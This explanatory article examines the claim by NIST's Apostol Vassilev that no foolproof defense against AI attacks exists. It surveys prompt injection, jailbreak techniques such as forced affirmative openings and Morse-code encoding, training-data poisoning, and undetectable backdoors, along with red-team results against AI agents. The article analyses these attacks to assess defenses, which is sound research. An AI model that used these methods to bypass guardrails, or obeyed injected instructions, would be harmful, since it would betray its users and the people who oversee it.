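# Apostol Vassilev's claim that no foolproof defense against attacks on AI exists

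## What Vassilev said, and three ways to read it

On January 4, 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a report on attacks against artificial intelligence. In the news release, NIST quoted computer scientist Apostol Vassilev, a coauthor of the report, on theoretical problems in securing AI algorithms "that simply haven't been solved yet." Vassilev added that anyone who says differently is "selling snake oil." Snake oil is an old American name for sham medicine, and security engineers use the term for products whose sellers promise more than they can deliver.

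NIST is an agency of the Department of Commerce that works on measurement and technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) states that its guidance is voluntary and creates no legal requirement. Vassilev wrote the report with Alina Oprea, a professor at Northeastern University, and with Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of Robust Intelligence, which sold AI security products. The report is mainly a catalogue of published attacks and of mitigations, which are measures that make an attack less likely or less harmful but are not guaranteed to stop it. A revised edition came out in March 2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), and NIST opened a draft of the next one to public comment in November 2026 (NIST, 2026). The new draft concentrates on agentic systems, which plan and carry out actions by themselves.

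Vassilev came to the subject from mathematics and cryptography. Researchr's profile *Apostol Vassilev* describes him as a research supervisor in NIST's Computer Security Division with a doctorate in mathematics from Texas A&M University. NIST's *Apostol Vassilev* (2019) lists his early papers, which are on numerical methods for solving equations. In 2018 NIST published a bulletin he co-wrote on automating the validation of cryptography, or checking that a product carries out an encryption algorithm correctly. NIST later gave him and his colleagues a group award for the resulting test system, which had run 2.3 million tests since 2019. In 2024 he and his co-authors measured AI security against cryptography.

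### The attacks and the guardrails

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on AI systems that learn from data, and of defenses against them. For general readers, NIST sorted the attacks into evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse.

In an evasion attack, someone alters the input to a finished system. Markings on a stop sign, for example, can make a self-driving car take it for a speed limit sign. Attackers usually calculate such changes. With full access to an image classifier, they can compute which small pixel changes push its output fastest toward the wrong label, and repeat the step until the label flips. People looking at the picture still see a stop sign. Keeping the model secret only partly protects it, because an attacker can build a substitute model, attack that, and use the same altered inputs on the original. Vassilev and colleagues noted that recent techniques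 that work only by querying the target typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker might slip abusive language into the conversation records a chatbot learns from, so that the chatbot treats it as ordinary speech. Oprea said in the release that controlling a few dozen training samples can be enough. Poisoning a model trained on web pages can be very simple, because publishers of large datasets often distribute only a list of web addresses, and some of those addresses expire. Anyone who buys an expired address can put new content there.

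Privacy attacks are attempts to learn sensitive information about the model or its training data. For example, an attacker may ask a chatbot many legitimate questions and use the answers to reverse engineer the model.

NIST used "abuse" to mean planting incorrect information in a web page or document that an AI system later absorbs, in order to repurpose the system. The report used the word more broadly, for any repurposing of a generative system (one that produces text, images or other media), including by a user who persuades a chatbot to write malicious software.

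Much of the later argument is about this last group, especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A company that builds a service on such a model usually puts its own instructions before the user's text. The model receives the instructions, the user's text and any retrieved documents as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues traced many of these systems' weaknesses to this lack of separation, and compared it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Prompt injection exploits the lack of separation by getting the model to treat an attacker's text as an instruction. The attacker can type the text directly or hide it in a document. For example, an email assistant may read a message that contains hidden instructions and send copies of that message to other people.

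Guardrails are the rules, filters and trained refusals that developers add to keep a system from producing forbidden output or taking forbidden actions. A jailbreak is a user's successful attempt to get past them. Some jailbreaks set one of the model's aims against another. For instance, the user may demand that every answer begin with an enthusiastic yes, after which the model tends to go along with the request. In others, the user puts the request into a form that the safety training did not cover, such as Morse code or another language. The authors wrote that the known defenses against jailbreaks give "a measure of protection but not full immunity."

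### No defense yet, no proof, or no hope

A foolproof defense would stop every attack of the kind it is meant for, including attacks that nobody has thought of. There are at least three ways to deny that AI has one:

- *Not yet*: no complete defense exists today.
- *No proof*: no defense in wide use comes with a proof that it is secure.
- *Never*: no complete defense is possible.

If the "never" claim is true, the other two follow, but neither of them implies "never." A defense could hold against every attack without anyone having proved that it does, and a long run of failures doesn't rule out a later success. A record of broken defenses supports "not yet," while "never" needs an impossibility result, which is a proof that no method can reach the goal under stated assumptions.

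The famous phrases of January 2024 do not all come from the same mouth, and they do not all make the same claim.

| Wording in the release | Whose words | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| "no foolproof way as yet to protect AI from misdirection" | NIST | Not yet |
| "there is no silver bullet" | NIST | Not yet; loosely, never |
| defenses "thus far are incomplete at best" | NIST, on the report's findings | Not yet |
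| defenses "currently lack robust assurances that they fully mitigate the risks" | Vassilev | No proof |
| theoretical problems "simply haven't been solved yet" | Vassilev | No proof; never remains open |

NIST also explained its "as yet" by saying that training datasets are far too large for people to monitor and filter successfully. Better tools could in principle solve that practical problem. Vassilev's reason was an unsolved theoretical problem, which could end with either a method that works or a proof that none exists. The word "yet" is consistent with both. In the same release, he encouraged researchers to come up with better defenses, which makes sense even if a complete defense is impossible, because a partial one is still useful.

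Read literally, the snake oil remark applies only to people who say that the theoretical problems have been solved. It doesn't apply to someone who sells a filter and admits that it misses some attacks, and two of Vassilev's co-authors worked for a company in that business. NIST gave a broader warning in a summary at the top of the release, telling developers and users to beware of anyone who claims to have a foolproof method.

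Vassilev also says in the release that AI is open to attacks that can cause "spectacular failures with dire consequences," a line that comes almost unchanged from the introduction to the 2024 report. The introduction compares machine learning with cryptography and doesn't mention snake oil. In it, Vassilev and his colleagues described cryptographic algorithms as secure "in an information-theoretic sense," so that engineers need only implement them well. They wrote that the widely used machine learning algorithms have no such security proofs, which is the plainest form of the "no proof" reading.

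The comparison somewhat overstates how secure cryptography is. Information-theoretic security means that even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns nothing. Most encryption in daily use does not meet that standard, because it relies on the assumption that certain mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, are too hard to solve in any reasonable time. A weaker contrast with AI remains, since cryptographers can often state precisely what they assume and prove what follows from it, while nobody has had a comparable starting point for the behavior of a large language model.

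Some machine learning defenses do come with proofs. The 2024 report covers several, which is why the "no proof" reading needs the words "in wide use." One is randomized smoothing, in which a classifier classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the most likely answer. For some inputs, this yields a certificate, which guarantees that *g*(*x* + *δ*) = *g*(*x*) for every change *δ* whose size is at most *r*, where *g* is the smoothed classifier, *x* the input and *r* a radius. An attacker who stays within the radius cannot change the answer. The certificate does not cover larger changes, and the method reduces accuracy.

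Differential privacy also has a proof. It adds calibrated noise to a computation so that the result reveals little about any one person's record. The strength of the guarantee depends on a number, *ε*. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any given result by a factor of at most *e* to the power *ε*, so a small *ε* means strong protection. Vassilev and colleagues reported that the US Census Bureau used a value of 19.61 for its 2020 release, which permits a factor of more than 300 million. The actual protection may be much better than this worst case, but the proof doesn't establish that.

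The report had a long record to draw on for "not yet." Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs. A later attack got past seven defenses that hide the information an attacker needs to calculate an attack, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 more proposals by designing a new attack for each. The report describes a cycle in which researchers publish a defense after testing it against weak attacks and others then break it, "a process that appears to iterate in perpetuity." Even that phrase describes what has happened so far, and the report goes on to list adversarial training, in which developers train a model on manipulated inputs with the correct labels attached, among the defenses that have proved resilient.

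The "never" reading also appeared in the January 2024 report, but only in outline. The report said that impossibility results had "started to appear in the literature" and that these set limits on widely used mitigations. A limit on particular techniques is much weaker than a proof that every technique must fail.

### How the claim hardened

Eleven weeks later Vassilev went further. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, slides dated March 20 for a federal advisory board, Vassilev (2024) first repeated that AI algorithms come with no information-theoretic guarantees. Worse, he wrote, impossibility results make the security problem "intractable in the existing AI paradigm." The obstacle is no longer just a missing proof, but the claim still has two qualifications. "Intractable" usually means too hard to solve in practice, which is weaker than impossible, and "the existing AI paradigm" leaves room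 for some other kind of AI, which he did not describe on the slide.

Researchers had recently claimed certifiable robustness for large language models. Vassilev wrote that such claims "fly in the face of" a 2023 impossibility result by David Glukhov and colleagues, and as confirmation he cited a new jailbreak that used pictures made of typed characters. The jailbreak is good evidence that the guardrails of the time could be bypassed, but it can't confirm that every possible guardrail can be.

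Vassilev made a more specific argument in an undated interview with Hello Future, the research magazine of the French telecommunications company Orange, after the 2024 report came out. Asked whether maliciously modified data can be detected, he said there is "no definitive scientific answer" and cited research indicating that nobody can distinguish data from two overlapping distributions. A distribution here is the pattern of which data appear and how often, and the two in question are those of the data a model should expect and the data an attacker supplies. As long as they overlap, he said, attackers "will always have a way in."

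Whether there is "always" an opening for attackers depends on whether the distributions of honest and malicious data overlap, and the size of the opening depends on how much they overlap. For a detector that judges one sample at a time, the false alarm rate and the missed attack rate must add up to at least the share that the two distributions have in common. If they overlap by 10%, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest data will miss at least 9% of malicious data. Such a detector can't be perfect, but it can still be useful. An attacker can try to increase the overlap by making malicious data look more ordinary, though data that looks entirely ordinary may also do less damage. So the argument supports Vassilev's claim for one kind of defense, filtering data by its statistical appearance, but it doesn't establish how much harm gets through.

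When the revised edition appeared in March 2025, Vassilev was more cautious. In Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks*, he said that all models are vulnerable at every stage of development, deployment and use, and that attacks are more numerous and more powerful than the available mitigations. He limited the comparison to "this stage" and to "the existing technology paradigms." This is the "not yet" reading again, since the balance between attacks and mitigations could change. The reporter also paraphrased him as mentioning theoretical limits on current techniques such as cleaning training data and building moral guardrails into language models.

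Two months later, on May 14, he gave another talk with a revised version of the 2024 slides. In Vassilev (2025), *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, the sentence about impossibility results ends with "making security intractable" and no longer mentions the existing AI paradigm. He may only have been shortening a slide, and elsewhere in the talk he pointed to CaMeL, a newly published defense for AI agents, as an example of how to filter inputs. Still, this was the broadest version of the claim in his talks and interviews up to then, and it relied on other people's theorems. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced his own proof about guardrails, which builds on the work of the logician Kurt Gödel.

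## The unsolved theoretical problems behind the claim

Vassilev's argument about unsolved theory starts from cryptography, where the one-time pad is the classic example of information-theoretic security. The pad combines each bit of a message with one bit of a random key. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts the encrypted bit 1. The message bit was 1 if the key bit was 0, and 0 if the key bit was 1. Both keys are equally likely, so the eavesdropper has learned nothing, and a faster computer will not help. But the key must be as long as the message, and nobody can safely use it twice.

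Everyday encryption has weaker support. Some systems come with a proof that breaking them would require solving a problem assumed to be too hard, but AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, has no such proof. Engineers trust it largely because it has withstood public attempts to break it since the late 1990s. Cryptography therefore depends partly on a track record, though a much better one than machine learning defenses have. Cryptography also has exact definitions of a break. In machine learning, nobody has an agreed mathematical definition of a harmful answer, or of a picture that people would recognize as a stop sign, so it is often unclear what a proof of security would have to establish.

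In the 2025 report, Vassilev and colleagues softened the comparison. They wrote that cryptography "often" relies on information-theoretic security, which they explained as formal proof of security "under certain conditions." Their definition is not the usual one, but it describes ordinary cryptography better. They still said that the widely used machine learning algorithms have no such proofs.

### Detecting attacks when the data overlap

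The introduction to the 2024 report cites two impossibility results. One concerns recognizing inputs unlike a model's training data, which would help catch some attacks. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the 2022 paper that the report cites. In their setting, a detector learns only from normal data and must then flag abnormal data it has never encountered. They call the task learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the best available rule, whatever the abnormal data turn out to be.

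A small example shows the choices that overlap leaves to a detector. Suppose a filter gives every input a suspicion score, and honest and malicious inputs receive these scores:

| Score | Honest inputs | Malicious inputs | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 5% | 5% |
| Medium | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| High | 8% | 30% | 8% |
| Very high | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 30% |

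The score distributions of benign and malicious inputs overlap by 30%. If the filter flags only very high scores, it wrongly flags 2% of benign inputs and misses 50% of malicious ones. If it also flags high scores, these error rates become 10% and 20%, and if it flags medium scores as well, they become 30% and 5%. The two rates never add up to less than the 30% overlap.

The best rule also depends on how common attacks are. If half of all inputs are malicious, flagging high and very high scores makes the fewest mistakes. If only one input in a thousand is malicious, 100,000 inputs include 100 attacks. The same rule catches 80 of them but raises 9,990 false alarms. Flagging nothing would make the fewest mistakes in that case, though a company that fears a single successful attack might accept the false alarms.

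The proof by Fang and colleagues uses this dependence. Let *α* be the weight given to missed attacks, so a rule's overall error is (1 − *α*) × (false alarm rate) + *α* × (miss rate). A learner that sees only normal data cannot tell what *α* is, so it must find one rule that is nearly the best for every *α*. This requires a single rule that can come as close as desired to both the lowest possible false alarm rate and the lowest possible miss rate. Both minimums are zero, because a rule that accepts everything has no false alarms and one that rejects everything has no misses. But where normal and attack data overlap, every rule must make one error or the other, so the task is not learnable.

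The result limits detection but doesn't show that attacks are undetectable. The theorem doesn't allow training on known attacks, which companies can collect and use, although the overlap between the distributions would still limit detection. The distributions also depend on what the detector measures. Two inputs with the same score may differ in their source or in the action requested, and a detector that uses this information may face less overlap.

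But removing the overlap doesn't always solve the problem. Fang and colleagues proved that for standard fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. They also found favorable cases, such as when normal and abnormal images clearly differ in both content and style. They concluded that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. A follow-up, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), gives algorithms for the learnable cases. In some of these cases, the amount of data needed depends on the distribution, so nobody can set it in advance.

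Attackers may also use inputs that stay within the normal distribution. Vassilev and colleagues cited Florian Tramèr's proof that detecting inputs with small malicious changes is essentially as hard as classifying them correctly, so adding a detector doesn't avoid the original problem. Anyone with a detector that works for changes up to a certain size could in principle build a classifier that withstands changes half as large, though running it might take an impractical amount of computation.

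### Censoring what a model says

The other result cited in the introduction comes from *LLM Censorship*, in which Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied language model filters that judge text by its meaning. Vassilev later used this result against claims of certified robustness. Glukhov and colleagues gave two arguments, which differ in how well they apply to real systems.

One argument uses Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. It implies that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter therefore can't correctly sort every possible program into permitted and forbidden. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that it doesn't technically apply to real ones. A filter could also avoid the difficulty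 by rejecting every program it can't show to be safe, but it would then reject many harmless ones.

Their other argument covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes, and that the user may be able to reverse the transformation by a method unavailable to the filter. It also assumes that a forbidden text is still forbidden when disguised if the recipient can recover the original.

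Suppose a model has four possible messages, and the provider permits A and B but forbids C and D. A user asks the model to swap A with C and B with D before it answers. If the output is A, the original may have been C, so under the third assumption the filter must block A as well, and it must block B for the same reason. Whenever a provider permits some messages and forbids others, a transformation exists that turns a forbidden message into a permitted one, so the provider must permit everything or nothing.

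The theorem is correct, but it sets a very high standard by counting a message as forbidden if it *could* be a disguised forbidden message for *some* user. This would rule out ordinary answers even to people who asked for no transformation. The theorem also assumes that the filter can check only the final output. A provider that can inspect the request and the model's intermediate work may find the content before the model disguises it. Glukhov and colleagues noted that the theorem doesn't cover input filters, for which they relied on Rice's theorem instead. They also noted that language models made mistakes when carrying out transformations, though a model with a code interpreter could avoid many of them.

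A provider can restore the guarantee by allowing only answers from an approved list. A bank's chatbot might work that way, but a general assistant would lose most of its usefulness. Glukhov and colleagues also pointed out that users can combine harmless answers into something forbidden, which a filter that checks one answer at a time can't prevent. They concluded that providers should treat censorship as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

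In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues added a related result by Yotam Wolf and colleagues. If a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behavior, some prompt can trigger it. Training that makes the behavior rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model vulnerable to such a prompt. The result doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find the prompt, which can matter more for a working defense than whether the prompt exists.

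### Backdoors that testing cannot find

In a section on supply chains, the 2024 report cites *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a 2022 paper by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir. A backdoor is hidden behavior that a particular signal activates. The paper is about a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier. The classifier performs normally, but a dishonest trainer can use a secret key to change any input slightly and make the classifier give a different answer.

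One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which people can check without being able to forge. The classifier behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, so a tester without the key would have to forge one to find an input that exposes the backdoor. This protects the backdoor from a tester who can only submit inputs and look at the answers. For some simpler types of model, they also proved that a backdoor can remain hidden from someone who can inspect the whole model.

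Vassilev and colleagues called these backdoors "information-theoretically undetectable," and kept the term in 2025. The term is too strong because the proofs assume that the tester has limited computing power and that certain mathematical problems are hard, as in most everyday cryptography. A tester with unlimited computing power could forge a signature and find the backdoor.

The result is still a serious problem for customers of untrusted suppliers, because they can't rule out every backdoor by testing a model. The situation is different for customers who control their own training. The result also concerns detection, so some changes to a model might still disable a backdoor that nobody has found. Vassilev and colleagues added the condition "if proven practical," and recommended controlling who has access to a model and vetting components from outside suppliers.

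### Accuracy and robustness

A defense that works may still make the system worse at its task. In 2024 Vassilev and colleagues wrote that it "is not possible" to maximize accuracy, robustness, fairness and other desirable properties at the same time. In 2025 they changed this to "may not be possible."

A 2019 proof by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues shows how accuracy on ordinary data can conflict with accuracy under attack. They imagined data with one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and many weak clues, each only slightly better than chance. Together the weak clues give almost perfect accuracy, but an attacker can reverse all of them with tiny changes. In this setting, a classifier with an error rate of *d* on ordinary data can be right on at most 19 × *d* of attacked data. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary data is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack. One that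 uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate on both ordinary and attacked data.

The conflict comes from how the data was constructed, and other tasks need not have it. People recognize a stop sign with or without an attacker's small changes, so high accuracy and robustness are compatible for such pictures, at least for human vision.

In May 2026, Jianwei Tai of Anhui University published a bound for models that control robots. These models take a camera image and a written instruction and produce an action. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, measured both properties as mutual information, which is the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Capability is the information that the model's action gives about an expert's action. Robustness is the information that the model's normal action gives about its action under attack, minus what the normal action reveals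 about the attacker's change. The theorem is:

capability + robustness ≤ *H* + *I*

*H* is the uncertainty in the expert's action, and *I* is the information that the original and attacked images share. Capability is at most *H* because nothing can reveal more about the expert's action than there is to know. Robustness is at most *I* because a model that processes the two images cannot add to the information they share. The sum of capability and robustness is therefore at most *H* + *I*.

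But this derivation doesn't force a trade-off, because it limits the two properties separately. Tai reports that for OpenVLA, a widely studied robot model, *H* is about 26 nats (a unit of information) and *I* is about 5,000 for small changes to the image. The model's actions can carry at most 38.8 nats, so capability and robustness together cannot exceed about 65. A tighter version of the bound, tailored to the part of the model that processes images, still allows 86 to 142 nats under somewhat larger changes. Tai found no violations in 308 tests and acknowledged that the general bound is loose, but at these settings both limits are too high to constrain the model.

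The attack results Tai collected are better evidence of a problem. In simulated tasks, changes people can't notice reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 95% to under 5%. Retraining on attacked images typically recovered 10–50% of the lost robustness and reduced accuracy on normal images by 5–15%. Current methods therefore involve a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, which the theorem doesn't explain.

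### Guarantees under narrower assumptions

Mathematicians have proved that some classifiers must be vulnerable, for example when the data have very many dimensions and meet certain other conditions. Higham (2023), in *Can We Rely on AI?*, suggested using such results to guide design, because a theorem no longer applies if an engineer makes sure that at least one of its assumptions doesn't hold. For instance, images with millions of pixels may vary in far fewer ways, so the theorem may not apply to a system that works with this smaller number of dimensions.

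Certified defenses are proven to work, but only against a limited range of attacks. One method against poisoning divides the training data into parts, trains a classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote. Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote 600 to 400. A poisoned example can affect only the classifier trained on its part, and changing one vote reduces the lead by two. An attacker who inserts 99 examples therefore can't change the result, whichever examples they choose. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who inserts many more, and each classifier learns from only a thousandth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate. Vassilev and colleagues called the results of certified training "encouraging," but said that applying it to very large models remained a challenge.

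Formal verification means proving that a system meets a precise requirement for every input in a given range. Suppose one unit of a neural network computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.2. Its output must lie between 0.6 and 1.1, so it is always positive. A verifier can calculate such ranges throughout the network and may be able to prove that the final answer never changes. In a large network the ranges tend to become too wide to prove anything useful, and more exact methods take much more computation. Vassilev and colleagues noted that engineers already use formal verification in avionics and cryptography, but its cost limits it mainly to areas where regulations require it.

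In the 2025 report, Vassilev and colleagues made the role of assumptions explicit, writing that fully robust systems may be mathematically impossible "without additional assumptions." They added an impossibility result about watermarks, which are hidden marks meant to identify AI-generated material. They said testing is still useful despite these theoretical limits, because it can close off many attacks and make the rest require more resources than some attackers have.

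### What attackers and defenders achieved

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Andy Zou and colleagues, describes a 2025 public competition that tested how well AI agents resisted attack. Participants attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios, trying to make them break their rules, for example by disclosing private data or carrying out forbidden financial transactions. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

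That is a success rate of about 3%, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance, 100 attempts would produce at least one success about 97% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but the organizers found a similar pattern when they tested 19 models on a selection of the strongest attacks. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more robust. The tests used models from early 2025, so the results don't measure the best systems of late 2026, but they are strong evidence that defenses at the time were incomplete.

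CaMeL, the defense that Vassilev mentioned in May 2025, limits what malicious instructions can do if a model fails to recognize them, whereas most defenses try to make the model recognize them. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described it that year in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In CaMeL, one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a small program, so a hidden instruction in an email can't add a step to the plan. Another model extracts information from emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but can't take actions. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks every action against security rules.

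The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for measuring how well agents resist prompt injection. With its guarantee in place, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defense. This drop of seven percentage points is much smaller than the loss of usefulness that comes with a fixed list of approved answers.

CaMeL's guarantee covers actions and the flow of data, and it depends on someone writing suitable security rules. False statements in an email can still lead to a false summary, and CaMeL doesn't stop users from jailbreaking a model themselves. It also doesn't contradict the theorem of Glukhov and colleagues, because it doesn't try to judge the meaning of everything a model writes.

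## The 2026 proof about guardrails, and whether it works

By the end of 2025, Vassilev had gone from saying that no foolproof defense existed yet to arguing that none ever could. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, set out to prove that no robust set of guardrails can enforce a policy on what users may ask. He revised the preprint in April 2026, adding an argument about the ambiguity of language. The final article, Vassilev (2026), appeared in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* that May. He had described the work in the preprint's abstract as an extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. He left Gödel out of the published abstract, but NIST mentioned Gödel when it announced the proof in June. Vassilev said in the announcement that "no finite set of guardrails" can withstand every adversarial prompt.

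The proof in the preprint doesn't establish that no foolproof defense against attacks on AI exists. Its main theorem is correct after a small repair, but it concerns facts about the length of computer programs, and a filter doesn't need to know these facts to block a prompt. Other researchers have proved limits that come closer to Vassilev's conclusion, though their results also show that a defender can often choose which kind of mistake to make.

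### The policy, the blocked prompts and the checker

In the paper, a policy is an organization's decision about which prompts its AI system will not accept. Vassilev writes Π for the policy, Ω for the set of all possible prompts, and Γ for the prompts that Π "deems unacceptable and blocks." A system is aligned if it processes acceptable prompts and blocks undesirable ones. It is secure if attackers can't force it out of alignment.

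The last component of the proof is a checker, *C*, which receives a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p*. It returns 1 only if *T* is true and *p* is a proof of *T* that the checker can verify. Vassilev also uses "checker" for guardrails of every kind, from filters on training data to approval steps for an agent's actions. Sorting prompts is a different task from verifying proofs, but he connects the two with an example in which *T* is the statement that *x* is an adversarial prompt unacceptable under the policy, so accepting a proof of *T* amounts to recognizing a forbidden prompt.

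### Gödel's theorem in terms of program length

In 1931 Gödel showed that formal systems for arithmetic leave some true statements unprovable. The modern form of his theorem covers any consistent system that includes addition and multiplication and whose proofs a computer could check. Adding one of these unprovable statements as a new axiom makes it provable, but other true statements remain unprovable.

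NIST described the theorem as a limit on systems "built on a finite number of rules," and said guardrails are such a system. But having a finite number of rules does not by itself produce a gap. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, point out that an algorithm can determine whether any statement in arithmetic with only addition is true. Applying Gödel's theorem to guardrails therefore requires showing that guardrails face the right kind of problem.

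Vassilev used a version that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It relies on the complexity of a text, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A million repetitions of "please" have low complexity because a short program can print them, whereas a million random letters need a program nearly as long as the text. Chaitin proved that every sound proof checker has a complexity limit. All but finitely many texts exceed this limit, but the checker can't verify that any particular text does.

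### The main theorem, step by step

Vassilev's Theorem 2 states that for any checker there is a truth about the blocked prompts for which the checker accepts no proof. The argument runs as follows:

1. There are infinitely many blocked prompts. Anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by putting a harmless request in front of it and adding "Ignore this," so no blocked prompt is the longest.
2. Choose a number *n*, and let *T* be the statement "every algorithm that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits." Fewer than 2 to the power *n* + 1 programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. *T* is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts *x*.
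3. Write a program that goes through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the short ones. If the checker accepts a proof of *T* for some prompt *x*, the program outputs *x* and stops.
4. This program has a fixed part, which includes the checker, and a part that stores *n*. Storing *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits, so for a large enough *n* the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
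5. If the program ever output a prompt, a program shorter than *n* bits would have produced a text that no such program can produce. It therefore never stops, which means that the checker accepts no proof of *T* for any blocked prompt.

Suppose the fixed part takes 1,000,000 bits and *n* is 2,000,000. Storing *n* adds 21 bits, so the program is 1,000,021 bits long. It can't output a prompt whose shortest program has more than 2,000,000 bits, although infinitely many blocked prompts are like this.

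Vassilev concluded that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy" and get the system to release harmful information. He added that the proof does not show attackers how to find these prompts.

### From unprovable statements to successful attacks

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a detailed critique of the proof, but readers can check the following objections against the preprint.

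The meaning of *T* changes between Vassilev's example and his proof. When he introduces the checker, his example of *T* is that a prompt is forbidden. In the proof, *T* is about the length of the shortest program that outputs the prompt. A checker that can't determine this length may still easily identify the prompt as forbidden.

For example, suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb." A filter with a few lines of code can find the word in any prompt, however long. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, so Theorem 2 applies to it, and some of those prompts have a complexity that the checker can't establish, but the filter still blocks them. This policy is too crude for real use, but it shows that the theorem doesn't imply that attackers can evade every policy.

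The unprovable statements are also about very unusual prompts. A program can print any text by containing it, so a text with a complexity above 2,000,000 bits must be at least about 250,000 characters long. Vassilev's example of an adversarial prompt, "Please give me instructions for making a bomb," is 360 bits long.

Another difficulty is that the search program needs a way to recognize the blocked prompts it runs through. If Γ contains only prompts that the policy blocks, which is how Vassilev defines it, the guardrails already catch every prompt that the theorem is about. If Γ instead contains every prompt that the policy *ought* to block, the program needs a reliable test for forbidden prompts, and the proof was supposed to show that no such test exists.

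The theorem holds despite this objection. If the program searches through all texts instead of only the blocked ones, it still can't stop, for the same reason. There are then truths the checker can't prove about infinitely many forbidden prompts, but also about infinitely many harmless ones, such as questions about the weather.

A simpler counterexample to Vassilev's statement to NIST is a single rule that refuses every prompt. This is a finite set of guardrails, and no prompt can get past it. The claim therefore needs a condition that the system remains useful. Vassilev's definition of alignment includes such a condition, because it requires an aligned system to process acceptable prompts, but the proof never uses it.

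### Prompts of limited length

Real systems accept only as much text as fits in their context window, so the number of possible prompts is finite. The step that relies on infinitely many blocked prompts therefore doesn't work for them. Vassilev's Theorem 3 is meant to cover this situation, and its proof has two cases.

If some blocked prompt has a complexity above *n*, the argument continues as before. If none does, programs of *n* bits or fewer can produce every blocked prompt, so *T* is false for all of them. Vassilev wrote that the checker then accepts no proof of *T* and "the theorem is satisfied." But the theorem requires a *true* statement that the checker can't verify, and a checker that rejects a false one is working correctly.

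The faulty case can easily arise. Developers measure context windows in tokens, and Vassilev puts the average token at four characters. A window of a million tokens holds about 4 million characters, or 32 million bits, and no prompt that fits has a complexity much above that. The argument works only if *n* is below this ceiling and above the length of the search program, which includes the checker. A checker of 1 million bits leaves plenty of room for such an *n*. But if the checker is itself a language model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, it has 128 billion bits, and no suitable *n* exists.

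For a finite set of prompts, a checker could also contain a table of every true statement of the form used in the proof. Nobody has a practical way to produce the table, but its existence is enough to contradict the claim that *every* checker misses one of these statements.

In the same section, Vassilev makes a better practical argument, that no organization could test every prompt that fits in a modern context window. There are more than 10 to the power 143 prompts of 100 characters, even using only lowercase letters and spaces. Testing prompts one at a time therefore can't establish security, but a proof can cover many prompts at once. For example, nobody needs to test the word filter on every prompt to know that it finds the word.

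Theorems 4 and 5 extend the argument from forbidden prompts to truths in general. Theorem 4, for prompts of unlimited length, is essentially Chaitin's result. Theorem 5 is the finite version and has the same gap as Theorem 3. Vassilev wrote that AI systems may still prove things unknown to humanity, but that there are truths "they will never be able to prove." Theorem 4 supports the weaker conclusion that each checker has truths it can't prove, though a checker with more axioms may be able to prove them.

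### Limits that come closer to the conclusion

A proof about guardrails should concern whether a text is forbidden. Amer and colleagues gave such a proof for guards that inspect a model's output. They assume the model can produce every possible text, and they call a policy decidable if an algorithm can always determine whether a text violates it. They proved that a perfect guard, which blocks all forbidden texts and allows all others, is possible if and only if the policy is decidable.

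If a policy is decidable, the algorithm that sorts the texts can serve as the guard. Conversely, a perfect guard would make the policy decidable, because a program could take any text, try prompts until the model produces it, and then read off the guard's verdict. If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, since a list of exceptions could correct any finite number of them.

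Rice's theorem shows that many policies about what programs do are undecidable. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unproven when the paper came out in November 2026. A user can put such a program in a prompt and ask an agent to run it, so the limit also applies to filters on prompts.

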